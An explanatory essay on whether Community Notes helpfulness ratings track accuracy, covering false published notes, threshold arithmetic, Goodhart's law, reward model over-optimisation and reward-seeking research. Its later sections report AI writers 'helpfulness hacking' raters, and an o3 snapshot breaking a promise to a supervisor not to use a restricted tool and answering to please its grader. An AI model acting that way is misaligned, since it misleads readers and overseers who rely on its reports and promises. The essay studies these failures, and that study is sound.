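# Rated helpfulness and accuracy: what a helpfulness threshold approves

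## What helpfulness ratings measure and how a threshold uses them

Helpfulness ratings record whether people found a piece of content helpful. Online platforms and AI developers collect them in large numbers because almost anyone can report whether an item helped, and nobody can check every item for truth. X (formerly Twitter) uses such ratings to decide which corrections appear under posts, and companies that build chatbots train them on similar judgements. Both hope that highly rated content will also tend to be true.

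A correction that appeared on X in October 2023 is a useful test of that hope. The newspaper Israel Hayom had reported that a bodyguard of the singer Taylor Swift had gone home to Israel to serve as a reservist, and the State of Israel's account celebrated the news with two photographs. X displayed a short correction by an anonymous user under the post. The user wrote that the man worked for Arrowhead Stadium in Kansas City and that one photograph came from Swift's concert there, so he "was never under her employment", and linked to the Daily Mail. The correction was specific, calm and sourced, but it was wrong. Bellingcat's *X’s Community Notes is Spreading False Information About Taylor Swift’s Bodyguard* (2023) traced the man through photographs and video at Swift's side in New York, Toronto and London over the previous 17 months. The writers of the Daily Mail article call him Taylor Swift's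 bodyguard and do not mention the stadium.

X's staff would not stop such a note. X tells users that its teams cannot edit notes. In *The Making of Community Notes*, a November 2024 interview with the team that designed the feature, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues explained that the company has no button for promoting or demoting an individual note and would sooner switch off the whole system. They allowed an exception only for notes that break the platform's rules. That left removal to the users who rated the note. After about 15 hours, enough of them had rated it down for it to disappear, but by then a second note with the same false claim and link had enough positive ratings to replace it. Between them, the two notes stayed up for two days, and they had more than two million views when Bellingcat published.

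### Propose, rate, publish

Twitter (now X) began testing Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Users who sign up as contributors can propose a note, a short text with sources, on a post they consider misleading. Other contributors rate the note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and can tick reasons for their answer. An algorithm turns the ratings into a score, and it scores a note highest when people who usually disagree both find it helpful. According to *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025), which describes a dataset of these notes, a note needs at least five ratings and a score above 0.40 to gain the status "Currently Rated Helpful" (Helpful status for short). Everyone on X can then see it. Meta's *Community Notes* describes the same basic rule for Meta's version, in which people who have disagreed in past ratings must agree that a note is helpful.

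Rated helpfulness is the score people give an item when asked whether it is helpful, or a total computed from such scores. An item is accurate if what it says is true and does not mislead. The 0.40 line is an approval threshold, the score at or above which a system publishes, releases or accepts an item. The score's calculation does not include accuracy. The designers use rated helpfulness, which they can measure, as a proxy for accuracy, which is what they care about. A misleading approval occurs when an inaccurate or misleading note reaches the threshold.

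Chatbot developers use ratings differently, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People first judge answers that a model has written, often by picking the better of two. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, which lets them score far more answers than people could read. Finally, they adjust the chatbot to produce answers the reward model scores highly. Unlike a threshold, which sorts existing texts, RLHF changes what the writer produces. A developer can also combine the two by training an AI system on past ratings and then submitting its notes to raters.

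### True, faithful to the source, useful

The bodyguard note had two faults, either of which can occur without the other. Its claim was false, and it lacked faithfulness to sources, meaning that it did not correctly report the article it cited.

In July 2023, a note under a video of a collapsing building in France attributed the damage to a gas explosion in Paris the month before and linked to Le Monde. Le Monde had reported a real explosion, though its cause was still undetermined, so a reader who followed the link would have found an article that roughly matched the note. But Full Fact's *Twitter community note about video of building collapsing in France is wrong* established that the video came from Montargis, a town about 60 miles away, after a night of rioting. The source was sound but unrelated to the footage. The note stayed public for a week, and the reasons displayed for its Helpful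 status included that it "provides important context".

*Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a study of health notes, describes the opposite fault. A post claimed that the American Heart Association had warned of irreversible heart conditions in 90 percent of vaccinated people. Raters gave Helpful status to a note that linked to a general page on heart disease risk that did not mention COVID-19 vaccines. A writer can be right to reject such a claim and still offer no evidence.

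Accuracy also requires more than literal truth. DW's *Fact check* (2025) describes a published note stating that Francesca Albanese, a United Nations special rapporteur, is not a lawyer. This is true in the narrow sense that Albanese never took the bar exam, but she studied law, has published on it, and is listed on the UN's website as an international lawyer. DW also objected to a note that put correct figures on knife crime by Black Londoners under an article about the early deaths of Black boys. Someone who thought the figures relevant would disagree with DW. Whether a true statement misleads depends partly on what the reader ought to have learned, and every study of accuracy has to make that judgement to some extent.

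A correct note may not be useful, for example when it appears under an obvious joke. Baxter and colleagues say people disagree about whether satire should have notes at all. They also question the value of showing a correct note that will not inform anyone, since readers who find it unfair may trust the system less. Raters also seem to consider whether a note is needed. *Fact-check?* (2026) counted ratings of notes on posts that users had asked to have verified. For notes that flagged the post as misleading, 54.3% of the "Not Helpful" ratings included the reason "Note not needed", while only 29.4% included "Incorrect". A low score is therefore weak evidence that a note is false.

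A low score also does not prove that a note would have been useless. In June 2026 a rumour spread on X that Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late ballot update. DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, reports that X displayed none of the about fifty notes written to correct it, because raters could not agree. A correction would have been useful to people who believed the rumour. Rated helpfulness records raters' answers, which can fail to reflect whether a note is useful or true.

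The evaluation form in *GitSearch* (2026), a paper on generating notes automatically, has separate questions on whether a note is factually correct, whether its sources exist, whether they directly support it, and how well it helps a broad audience. On X, the rater's main answer covers all of these at once.

### Do people find accurate content more helpful?

A system that approves notes by their helpfulness ratings assumes that those ratings reliably rise with accuracy. Baxter and colleagues hold a strong form of this assumption. In their experience, people with a long record of disagreeing tend to agree that a note is helpful only when it is also very accurate. An appealing argument for this is that a slanted falsehood may please one camp, but the other camp has a motive to find the mistake and will withhold its approval.

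Some research suggests that raters care about evidence. *Community-Based Fact-Checking on Twitter's Birdwatch Platform* (2021) found that good sources made up 21% of the reasons early raters ticked for calling a note helpful. The finding stated in the title of *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (2025) also supports this. Raters can also check notes, since a note on X has at most 280 characters, which leaves few claims to verify, and the links are provided. Experiments suggest that ordinary people are capable of this. Wack, Warren and Alam (2026), in *The Laziness of the Crowd*, cite earlier work in which politically balanced groups of as few as twelve laypeople judged news headlines about as accurately as professional fact-checkers. But participants in such experiments have to evaluate what the researchers give them, while contributors on X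 can skip whatever they like.

The first doubt is that raters may judge what is easy to see instead of checking the source. A rater had to open and read the Daily Mail article to find out whether it supported the bodyguard note, but could see in a second or two that the note was clear and had a link. The 2021 tally fits this doubt as well as it fits the hopeful reading, because "clear" drew 24% of the ticks, slightly more than good sources and level with "informative". None of the named reasons in the tally was simply that the note was true.

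Wack and colleagues provide the best evidence that effort matters. They took 2,250 posts about vaccines on which somebody had proposed a note between January 2024 and June 2025, and asked 382 survey participants how hard each claim would be to fact-check. The posts judged easiest received a Helpful note 9.3% of the time, against 5.0% for the hardest. Contributors had proposed notes on hard and easy posts at the same rate, but the best note on a post drew nearly 25 fewer ratings among the hardest posts than among the easiest. The harder claims were no more likely to be true according to an automated fact-check, so accuracy doesn't appear to explain why fewer of them received a Helpful note.

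This is evidence that raters avoid some notes, but not that they approve false ones. A note that nobody rates cannot pass the threshold, so the direct effect is missing corrections. Still, if people avoid notes that take work to evaluate, some of those who do rate them probably haven't done the work.

Wu and colleagues go further and argue that raters mistake fluent writing for accuracy. Two experts examined 89 notes that raters had found helpful but that the researchers' automated check had flagged as misrepresenting relevant sources. The experts found claims the sources did not support, distorted readings, and conclusions broader than the evidence allowed. This is good reason to think raters overlook mismatches between notes and links. The claim about fluency is less well supported, because a rater who never opened the link would make the same mistake however the note was written.

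Disagreement between camps may not help much here either. It protects against errors that one side wants to expose, but many errors are of no political use to anyone. Baxter and colleagues come close to conceding this when they say that, on a topic that divides nobody, people will agree that a note is helpful even if its source is not quite as good.

A polished note can still fail to win approval. In October 2025 a proposed note wrongly dated MSNBC's footage of a large "No Kings" protest in Boston to 2017. It had the same qualities as the bodyguard note, including a fair-minded acknowledgement that the real rally had been large, and it linked to Wikipedia, Reuters and USA Today. Thompson (2025), in *Fact Check*, used landmarks to show that the 2017 crowd had stood in a different part of Boston Common, and found similar aerial footage that a local station had broadcast live twenty minutes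 before MSNBC's. PolitiFact (2025) adds that an AI system wrote the note and that its links did not prove the claim. The note never gained Helpful status, but screenshots of the draft spread widely and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the false date.

The screenshot is weak evidence that raters caught the error, because it showed the note still waiting for ratings. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) found that well over three-quarters of the notes written since that September, by people and AI systems alike, remained unrated. In one of the clearer cases CJR gives, raters voted against publishing an AI-written note that placed an event of September 2025 after the end of Donald Trump's presidency, but a reader could spot that mistake without following a link.

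### "Helpfulness hacking"

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed that AI systems should write notes alongside people while only people continue to rate them. Three of the paper's nine authors worked on Community Notes at X, including Baxter and Coleman, who had defended the link between agreement and accuracy in the interview seven months earlier. The first risk they listed was that AI systems trained to maximise helpfulness scores might become very good at writing persuasive, seemingly neutral notes that are not accurate. They warned that if rated helpfulness does not correlate perfectly with accuracy, "highly-polished but misleading notes could be more likely to pass the approval threshold".

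Helpfulness ratings don't correlate perfectly with accuracy. If they did, a false note could never outscore a true one, yet the false bodyguard note was displayed while accurate notes on other posts were not. We don't yet know how weak the correlation is, or how much weaker it becomes when a writer is trying to score well.

Li and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking", which means raising the helpfulness score without supplying the accuracy it was meant to indicate. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. If raters favour an even tone and three links, a model trained on their ratings will learn to produce both, for false claims as readily as for true ones, unless raters mark the false ones down.

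They expected the risk to grow as models improved, because more capable models could not only write better prose but also research and assemble a seemingly robust body of evidence for nearly any claim. That would weaken raters' best safeguard, which is checking the sources. Opening the linked article was enough to expose the bodyguard note, because the article did not support it. A more capable writer would find an article that appeared to support the claim, and a conscientious rater who checked it would be reassured.

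This was a forecast in 2025. Li and colleagues cite studies of flattery by chatbots, models that exploit loopholes in their tasks, and the persuasiveness of AI-written arguments. None of these studies measured Community Notes itself. Li and colleagues also thought feedback from raters could teach models to write more accurate notes, and that AI could make checking easier. In one proposal, an AI system attacks a note and looks for misused sources, another defends it, and the human rater decides between them. They acknowledged that such assistants might make the same errors as the AI systems writing the notes.

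## How selecting on an imperfect rating lets misleading content through

Li and colleagues warned in 2025 that polished but misleading notes could become more likely to pass the approval threshold. An invented example can be used to check the arithmetic behind part of that warning. Suppose contributors propose 10,000 notes, of which 8,000 are accurate and 2,000 are misleading. Raters tend to prefer the accurate ones, but not reliably. Scores for accurate notes follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 0, and scores for misleading notes follow one centred on −1. Both have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. The platform publishes every note that scores above 1.5. None of these figures comes from X, where researchers have to estimate accuracy by checking real notes.

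### Counting the approvals

To pass, an accurate note has to score 1.5 standard deviations above the average for accurate notes. About 6.68% of a normal distribution lies above that point, so about 534 of the 8,000 accurate notes pass. Misleading notes average a point lower, so to pass, one has to score 2.5 standard deviations above the average for misleading notes. Only 0.62% of the distribution lies above that point, so about 12 of the 2,000 pass. The platform publishes nearly 550 notes, and about 2.3% of them are misleading, compared with 20% of the notes proposed.

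That is good filtering for such an unreliable rating. It works because high scores are much rarer among misleading notes than among accurate ones. At a score of *s*, the curve for accurate notes is *e*^(*s* + 0.5) times as high as the curve for misleading ones, so each extra point multiplies the odds that a note is accurate by *e*, or about 2.7. Those odds are 4 to 1 before anyone rates the note, and about 30 to 1 if it scores exactly 1.5.

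Now suppose every contributor gets a writing tool that adds one point to a note's score without changing what the note claims. Accurate notes now average 1 and misleading notes 0. To be published, an accurate note must score only 0.5 above the average for accurate notes, which 30.9% do. A misleading note must score 1.5 above the average for misleading notes, which 6.68% do. The platform publishes 2,468 accurate notes and 134 misleading ones, a misleading share of 5.1%. Misleading approvals have risen almost elevenfold, while accurate approvals have risen less than fivefold. Misleading approvals rise proportionally more because misleading notes started further out in the tail, where a bell curve thins fastest.

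The tool could also help only the misleading notes, perhaps because accurate notes already had clear sentences and respectable links, while the misleading ones used to look shabby. Both groups' ratings would then centre on 0, and 6.68% of each group would pass. Of the published notes, 20% would be misleading, the same share as among the proposed ones, so approval would give no information about whether a note is accurate.

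The table shows approvals per 10,000 proposed notes in each situation, together with the effect of raising the threshold by one point.

| Change to scores | Approved at 1.5 (accurate / misleading) | Misleading share | Approved at 2.5 (accurate / misleading) | Misleading share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 534 / 12 | 2.3% | 50 / fewer than 1 | 0.9% |
| +1 for every note | 2,468 / 134 | 5.1% | 534 / 12 | 2.3% |
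| +1 for misleading notes only | 534 / 134 | 20% | 50 / 12 | 20% |
| +2 for misleading notes only | 534 / 617 | 54% | 50 / 134 | 73% |

When every note gains a point, raising the threshold by a point restores the original set of approved notes, because each note is as far above or below the threshold as it was before. A platform on which most rumours go uncorrected might reasonably choose not to do this, since the tool brought it about 1,930 extra accurate notes along with about 120 extra misleading ones.

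When only misleading notes gain a point, raising the threshold cuts misleading approvals from 134 back to 12, but it also cuts accurate approvals from 534 to 50, so the misleading share stays at 20%. The two kinds of note now have the same distribution of ratings, so no threshold can separate them. If the tool adds two points to misleading notes, they outscore accurate notes on average, and a higher threshold raises the misleading share of what is published. Either raters have to start noticing the difference between accurate and misleading notes again, or the platform needs another check.

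A rise in everyone's scores is the fixable problem, and it is also easier to notice. It increases total approvals from about 550 to 2,600, which any operator would see. Adding one point to misleading notes alone increases approvals only to about 670, which an operator could mistake for a busy month.

### What a weak correlation does and doesn't do

Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, from 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect one). In the original example, the correlation between a note's score and its accuracy is only about 0.37. This is the square root of 0.16/1.16, because the gap between the two groups contributes 0.16 to the variance of the scores and the spread within each group contributes 1. Adding a point to every note's score doesn't change the correlation, but misleading approvals rise almost elevenfold. So a platform can't work out from the correlation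 alone how many misleading notes it will publish.

Nor does a weak correlation make selection harmful. To see this, let accuracy vary by degree, as it does in a long answer with many claims, and measure both accuracy and score in standard deviations from their averages. If the two are jointly normal with correlation *r*, then

accuracy = *r* × score + an error unrelated to the score.

The error averages zero at every score, so expected accuracy at a score of *h* is *r* × *h*. A best-of-*n* system generates *n* candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. The highest of 16 random draws from a normal distribution averages about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.3, the chosen candidate is on average 0.3 × 1.77, or about 0.53, standard deviations more accurate than a typical one.

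With 1,000 candidates, the winner's score averages 3.24 and its accuracy averages 0.97. The score greatly overstates the winner's accuracy, but selection still makes the content more accurate. In this model, expected accuracy keeps rising as selection gets stricter.

Selection can do harm only if one of the model's assumptions fails. Either the optimisation itself changes the relation between score and accuracy, as the tool did when it improved only misleading notes, or the errors in the scores have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are much more common than under a bell curve.

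Heavy tails in the error change how an item reaches a very high score. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analyse a threshold rule almost identical to the one used here, writing the score as true quality plus an independent error. If the error has light tails and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of items above the threshold grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error has heavy tails, and sufficiently heavier ones than quality has, that average falls back to the average of the whole pool, because nearly every item above a very high threshold got there through one huge error in its favour.

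The same thing happens to the invented notes if the bell curves are replaced with Student's *t*-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which looks similar in the middle but has much fatter tails. With the centres still at 0 and −1, about 8.7% of approved notes are misleading at a threshold of 1.5, 10.1% at 2.5, and about 16% at 10. The share rises because a one-point disadvantage matters very little among notes that passed because of ten-point errors. A stricter threshold therefore approves a larger share of misleading notes than a moderate one does. As the threshold keeps rising, that share approaches the 20% found in the original pool but never exceeds it.

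El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful. They prove that which one applies depends on the tails of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal.

### The trouble with looking only at approved notes

The correlation between score and accuracy among published notes understates how well the ratings screen out misleading notes. In the original example, the ratings cut the misleading share from 20% to 2.3%, but the correlation is only about 0.04 among published notes, compared with 0.37 among all notes. A researcher who used only published notes, because they are easy to collect, would wrongly conclude that the ratings were nearly worthless.

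The correlation vanishes among approved notes because approval removes most of the variation in scores. Approved accurate notes score 1.94 on average and approved misleading ones 1.82, so approval shrinks the gap from one point to about an eighth of a point. Most of the useful sorting happened at the threshold, and the data don't include the rejected notes.

It is just as easy to overestimate the effect of the ratings. If a platform finds that 97.7% of its published notes are accurate, the ratings may have filtered out inaccurate notes, or contributors may have proposed notes that were 97.7% accurate to begin with. The platform can only tell which by checking a sample of the unpublished notes.

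Selection can also create a correlation that does not exist in the full pool of notes. Suppose a note's score is the sum of its accuracy and polish, which are unrelated and normally distributed with the same spread. Among notes that score more than 1.5 standard deviations above average, accuracy and polish have a correlation of about −0.74, because a less polished note needs more accuracy to pass. Someone who studied only published notes might then take good writing as a sign of inaccuracy.

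### Goodhart's law and its four types

These failures are examples of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody puts pressure on it to control something. The broader popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," is too strong if taken literally, because the platform in the example uses its score as a target and the score still filters out most misleading notes.

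In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways the relation between a goal and its proxy can break down. Their starting model also uses a threshold, with a regulator that accepts everything scoring at or above it.

In **regressional Goodhart**, choosing items with high scores also chooses items with lucky errors. This explains all 12 misleading approvals in the original example, since each of those notes scored at least 2.5 points above the average for its kind. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this type unavoidable with any inexact measure. But it is also predictable. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates it with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone, and suggests the remedy is to "just use Bayes", meaning to discount the score for its known unreliability. A platform that knew both curves could calculate that a note scoring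 exactly 1.5 has a 3.3% chance of being misleading, and set its threshold according to the risk it would accept.

**Extremal.** The relation that holds for ordinary items may not hold for extreme ones. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Suppose 20 misleading notes are added to the original 10,000, and all score above 3 for an unusual reason, perhaps because they contain a joke that both political camps enjoy. At a threshold of 1.5, they raise the misleading share from 2.3% to 5.7%. Only about 11 of the original notes score above 3, nearly all of them accurate. If the platform reacts by raising the threshold to 3, about 65% of what it publishes is therefore misleading, which it could not have predicted from notes with ordinary scores.

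**Causal.** A proxy can accompany the goal without causing it, in which case raising the proxy does not advance the goal. Careful contributors probably check their facts and also write clearly, so clarity is a fair sign of accuracy. The writing tool made notes clearer without making contributors more careful, so every note gained a point but none became more accurate. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills. Scores on two tests may both rise, but a good result on one is then weaker evidence of how a pupil will do on the other.

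In the **adversarial** case, other people have goals of their own and respond to the measure. The tool that helps only misleading notes is an example if their writers adopted it to get past raters. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a subtler method that doesn't require falsifying any measurement. With notes, a lobby could look for subjects on which raters are too generous and propose notes on those subjects that suit its interests. The platform would then select overrated notes by its own rule, including the lobby's.

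The adversarial type also includes what Manheim and Garrabrant call cobra effects, in which the regulator creates the problem by rewarding the measure. The name comes from a story about colonial India in which the British authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. The "helpfulness hacking" that Li and colleagues warned of fits this pattern, with the AI system's developer acting as the regulator.

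A real failure can belong to several types at once. Distinguishing the types is useful mainly because they need different remedies. A platform can discount a noisy score or raise a threshold that has become too easy to meet, but neither helps when raters can no longer tell notes apart.

### Measuring the point where more optimisation hurts

Finding out whether training a language model against human ratings ever reaches the harmful stage takes experiments, and each measurement needs many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced those judgements with a "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. It had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a rough measure of its size). They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the answer with the higher gold score, and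 held back a tenth of the pairs for testing. On the rest they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict the gold model's choices.

They then optimised a language model against each proxy, either by best-of-*n* or by reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score it was supposed to represent. At first both scores rose. Later the proxy score kept rising while the gold score fell, an effect called reward model over-optimisation.

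To say how much optimisation is too much, Gao and colleagues measured how far the language model's output had moved from where it started. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and took its square root, *d*. For best-of-*n* the divergence has an exact formula, log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. It grows slowly, from about 1.8 for 16 candidates to 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. Two simple curves fitted the gold score *R*:

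- for best-of-*n*, *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)
- for reinforcement learning, *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

Here *α* sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and *β* sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Both depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = *e*^(*α*/*β* − 1) and returns to its starting level about 2.7 times further out. Gao and colleagues point out that the reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

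The form of the best-of-*n* curve also held on new data. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and only then ran the experiment with up to 60,000. A successful prediction is stronger evidence than a fit to data already collected, because it's easy to find a formula that fits existing data.

Larger proxies had smaller values of *β*, so they could be optimised against further and the gold score reached a higher peak. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The size of the language model being trained had little effect on when the gold score peaked. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked after almost the same amount of drift.

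Many developers add a penalty for drifting from the original model to try to prevent over-optimisation. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, and it did not improve the gold score for the same amount of drift. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

Gao and colleagues connect the curves to the four types. Regressional error alone cannot explain a falling gold score. If the proxy were the gold score plus well-behaved noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall, just as best-of-16 helped even with a correlation of 0.3. They attribute the fall mainly to the extremal type. As the language model changes, it produces answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, for instance, the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher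 scores after the extra length has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments, where optimised models wrote very long answers to questions that called for short ones.

A developer trains a reward model to predict human ratings and hopes that more accurate answers get higher ratings. The reward model can predict the ratings badly, and the ratings themselves can favor inaccurate answers. Gao and colleagues measured the first failure but excluded the second by treating the gold model as correct. They name this as the study's main limitation, and mention people who choose answers that only appear to match what they want. Their curves would look the same if the gold model gave high scores to persuasive falsehoods. Testing for the second failure requires human evaluators and questions with known answers, and researchers who ran such a test found that training could make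 wrong answers more convincing.

### What later work changed

The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model, in some newer methods that train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences between answers as the gold measure and found that the 2022 reinforcement learning curve described these methods well too, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in *d* fitted about as well as the 2022 curve, so the exact formula is less certain than the general shape. The experiments also suggest that smaller models rely more on simple features such as length, and correcting for length did not remove the problem.

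The effect of the amount of rating data is less clear. Gao and colleagues found that more data helped, but not regularly enough to fit a formula, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still lists this as a gap.

Kwa and colleagues proved that limiting drift can't keep a model safe from errors in its reward if those errors have heavy tails. A model could answer normally almost all the time and, very rarely, produce an output with a huge undeserved score. Its average reward would then be arbitrarily high and its drift close to zero, but its answers would be no better than before.

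After showing that heavy tails would be dangerous, the researchers looked for them and mostly found none. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, gave to 16,000 texts written by a chatbot roughly followed a normal curve, as did a smaller model's scores on random text. A computer search for text that would earn extreme rewards from Starling found only modest rewards, though it covered a tiny part of the possibilities.

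Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality should not produce the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are not independent of quality, because outputs that earn large undeserved rewards probably have features that also make them worse. They allow that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier-tailed errors than the open ones. Dependence seems the likelier explanation and the one to measure first, since the long answers already show how it could arise.

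Rating errors that depend on quality can do damage even when they have light tails and average out to zero. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the measurement is exact for very good and very bad items but very noisy for middling ones, with errors spread twice as widely as quality. Applied to notes, this would mean that raters agree about excellent and terrible notes but are erratic about the rest. As the threshold rises, middling notes with lucky ratings come to outnumber excellent notes, because excellent notes are even rarer at those scores. Raising the threshold further then no longer improves the quality of the approved notes.

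### Models that respond to what they think the grader wants

In 2022, Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial failures, because their models were not capable enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately. They warned that their curves might not hold for models that could. Work from 2026 concerns models that reason about how their answers will be scored.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) study what they call reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A reward-seeking model forms an idea of its grader, the process that scores its output, and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. This is hard to detect from behaviour alone, because a model trying to do the task well acts the same way as one trying to get a high score, as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

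The researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by changing what the model believed. They made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented articles and papers. In one set, the grader preferred one style of code and the users preferred another. In the other set, these preferences were reversed. If each copy then wrote code in the style its own grader preferred, that was evidence of reward-seeking. Training only one copy would have been weak evidence, because a model that reads a lot about one style may start using it for other reasons.

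The researchers applied this to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Later snapshots sided with the grader more often. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it could not finish the task without it. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time if its documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. The model's sensitivity to users and developers, tested against a party other than the grader, changed much less over the run.

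A shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), includes a plainer case. When a user asked a late snapshot of the model for a random odd number, and a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, the model answered 4.

Some evidence supports the measurement. When Højmark and colleagues deliberately trained models to flatter users, graders or OpenAI's leadership, a test on short programming tasks correctly identified which party each model favoured. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on its tasks also followed the grader much more than the ordinary version did. The average gap between copies was 86 percentage points for the cheating version and 33 for the ordinary one. But a second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less. None of these tests involved helpfulness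 ratings or the accuracy of notes.

If note writers behaved this way, the example could no longer assume that the writing tool adds a fixed number of points. A reward-seeking writer would adjust to whoever was rating, so it might be careful when it expected raters to open the links and careless when it did not. A test with careful raters would then overstate the writer's accuracy with other raters.

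Explanations of why training would produce such a habit are still partly theoretical. A trick that suits one grader earns reward on one kind of task, whereas working out what each grader rewards helps on many. *Physics of RL*, an essay built around a toy mathematical model, argues that more varied training therefore makes reward-seeking more likely. With enough variety in the model, the habit can become dominant even when it is very rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, 3 December 2026) attempts to make such arguments measurable. It introduces a formal framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for calculating which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked the framework against several real training set-ups.

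The day after, vigji (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that the o3 result did not replicate on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have released versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. This is evidence against treating reward-seeking as an automatic result of this kind of training, though one small course project on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 findings.

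## How Community Notes decides which notes to publish

The invented notes in the previous section came with scores, but X has to calculate its scores from raters' answers. Raters differ in their politics and in how generously they rate, and they choose which notes to rate. X uses a bridging algorithm, which rewards agreement between people who usually disagree. The code and data are public. By October 2026, the data included 3.13 million notes and 235 million ratings, according to *Fact-check?*.

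### From ratings to a note score

A rating of "Helpful" counts as 1, "Somewhat Helpful" as 0.5 and "Not Helpful" as 0. The algorithm predicts each rating by adding four parts:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note score + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Generosity is how readily a rater calls notes helpful in general. Viewpoint is a position on a line with zero in the middle, and raters don't have to declare theirs. Raters who like the same notes end up on the same side of zero, along with those notes. The product in brackets is positive when a rater and a note are on the same side, which raises the predicted rating, and negative when they are on opposite sides, which lowers it. The note score is the approval that generosity and viewpoint don't account for.

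A computer searches for the numbers that bring the predictions closest to the real ratings. Because most people rate few notes, many different sets of numbers would fit about equally well. To deal with this, the Twitter team that designed the algorithm penalised large numbers (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022, *Birdwatch*). The penalty is higher for the note score (0.15) than for viewpoints (0.03), so the computer attributes approval to shared viewpoint wherever it can. The team preferred missing some good notes to publishing bad ones.

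Suppose 100 people rate each of two notes, and all of them would give a typical note 0.4. Half the possible raters have a viewpoint of 0.7 and half have −0.7. Each note gets 90 "Helpful" ratings and 10 "Not Helpful" ones. For the first note, all the "Helpful" ratings come from one side and all the "Not Helpful" ratings from the other. For the second, each side gives 45 "Helpful" ratings and 5 "Not Helpful" ones. With X's penalties, and the raters' own numbers held fixed, the first note gets a score of 0.11 and a viewpoint of 0.68, while the second gets a score of 0.46 and a viewpoint of zero.

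*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) lists the main conditions for Helpful status: a note score of at least 0.40, a viewpoint score between −0.5 and 0.5, and a minimum surplus of helpful over unhelpful ratings. In the 2022 version of the algorithm, notes scoring −0.08 or lower were marked "Not Helpful", and those scoring between −0.08 and 0.40 stayed at "Needs More Ratings".

The algorithm calculates the scores more than once. In the pilot, it first left out people who had given fewer than ten ratings and notes that had received fewer than five, then gave each remaining note a provisional status. Next it removed raters whose early ratings had matched those statuses less than 66% of the time, and authors whose notes had done badly. This cut roughly half of the raters and half of the ratings. The algorithm then calculated the scores again. X now repeats the process every hour. A note's status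 can change until the note is two weeks old, when X locks the result.

Meeting the 0.40 threshold is the main way notes get published, but no longer the only one. X has added other scoring models, including one in late 2025 that can publish notes with fewer ratings after the main model has initially scored them.

### Why the pilot gave up counting votes

Birdwatch originally recommended a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". Both notes in the invented case would have passed. Outside researchers pointed out that an organised group could exploit such a rule. Wojcik and colleagues worried that a large group might sincerely approve a misleading note because it matched their existing beliefs.

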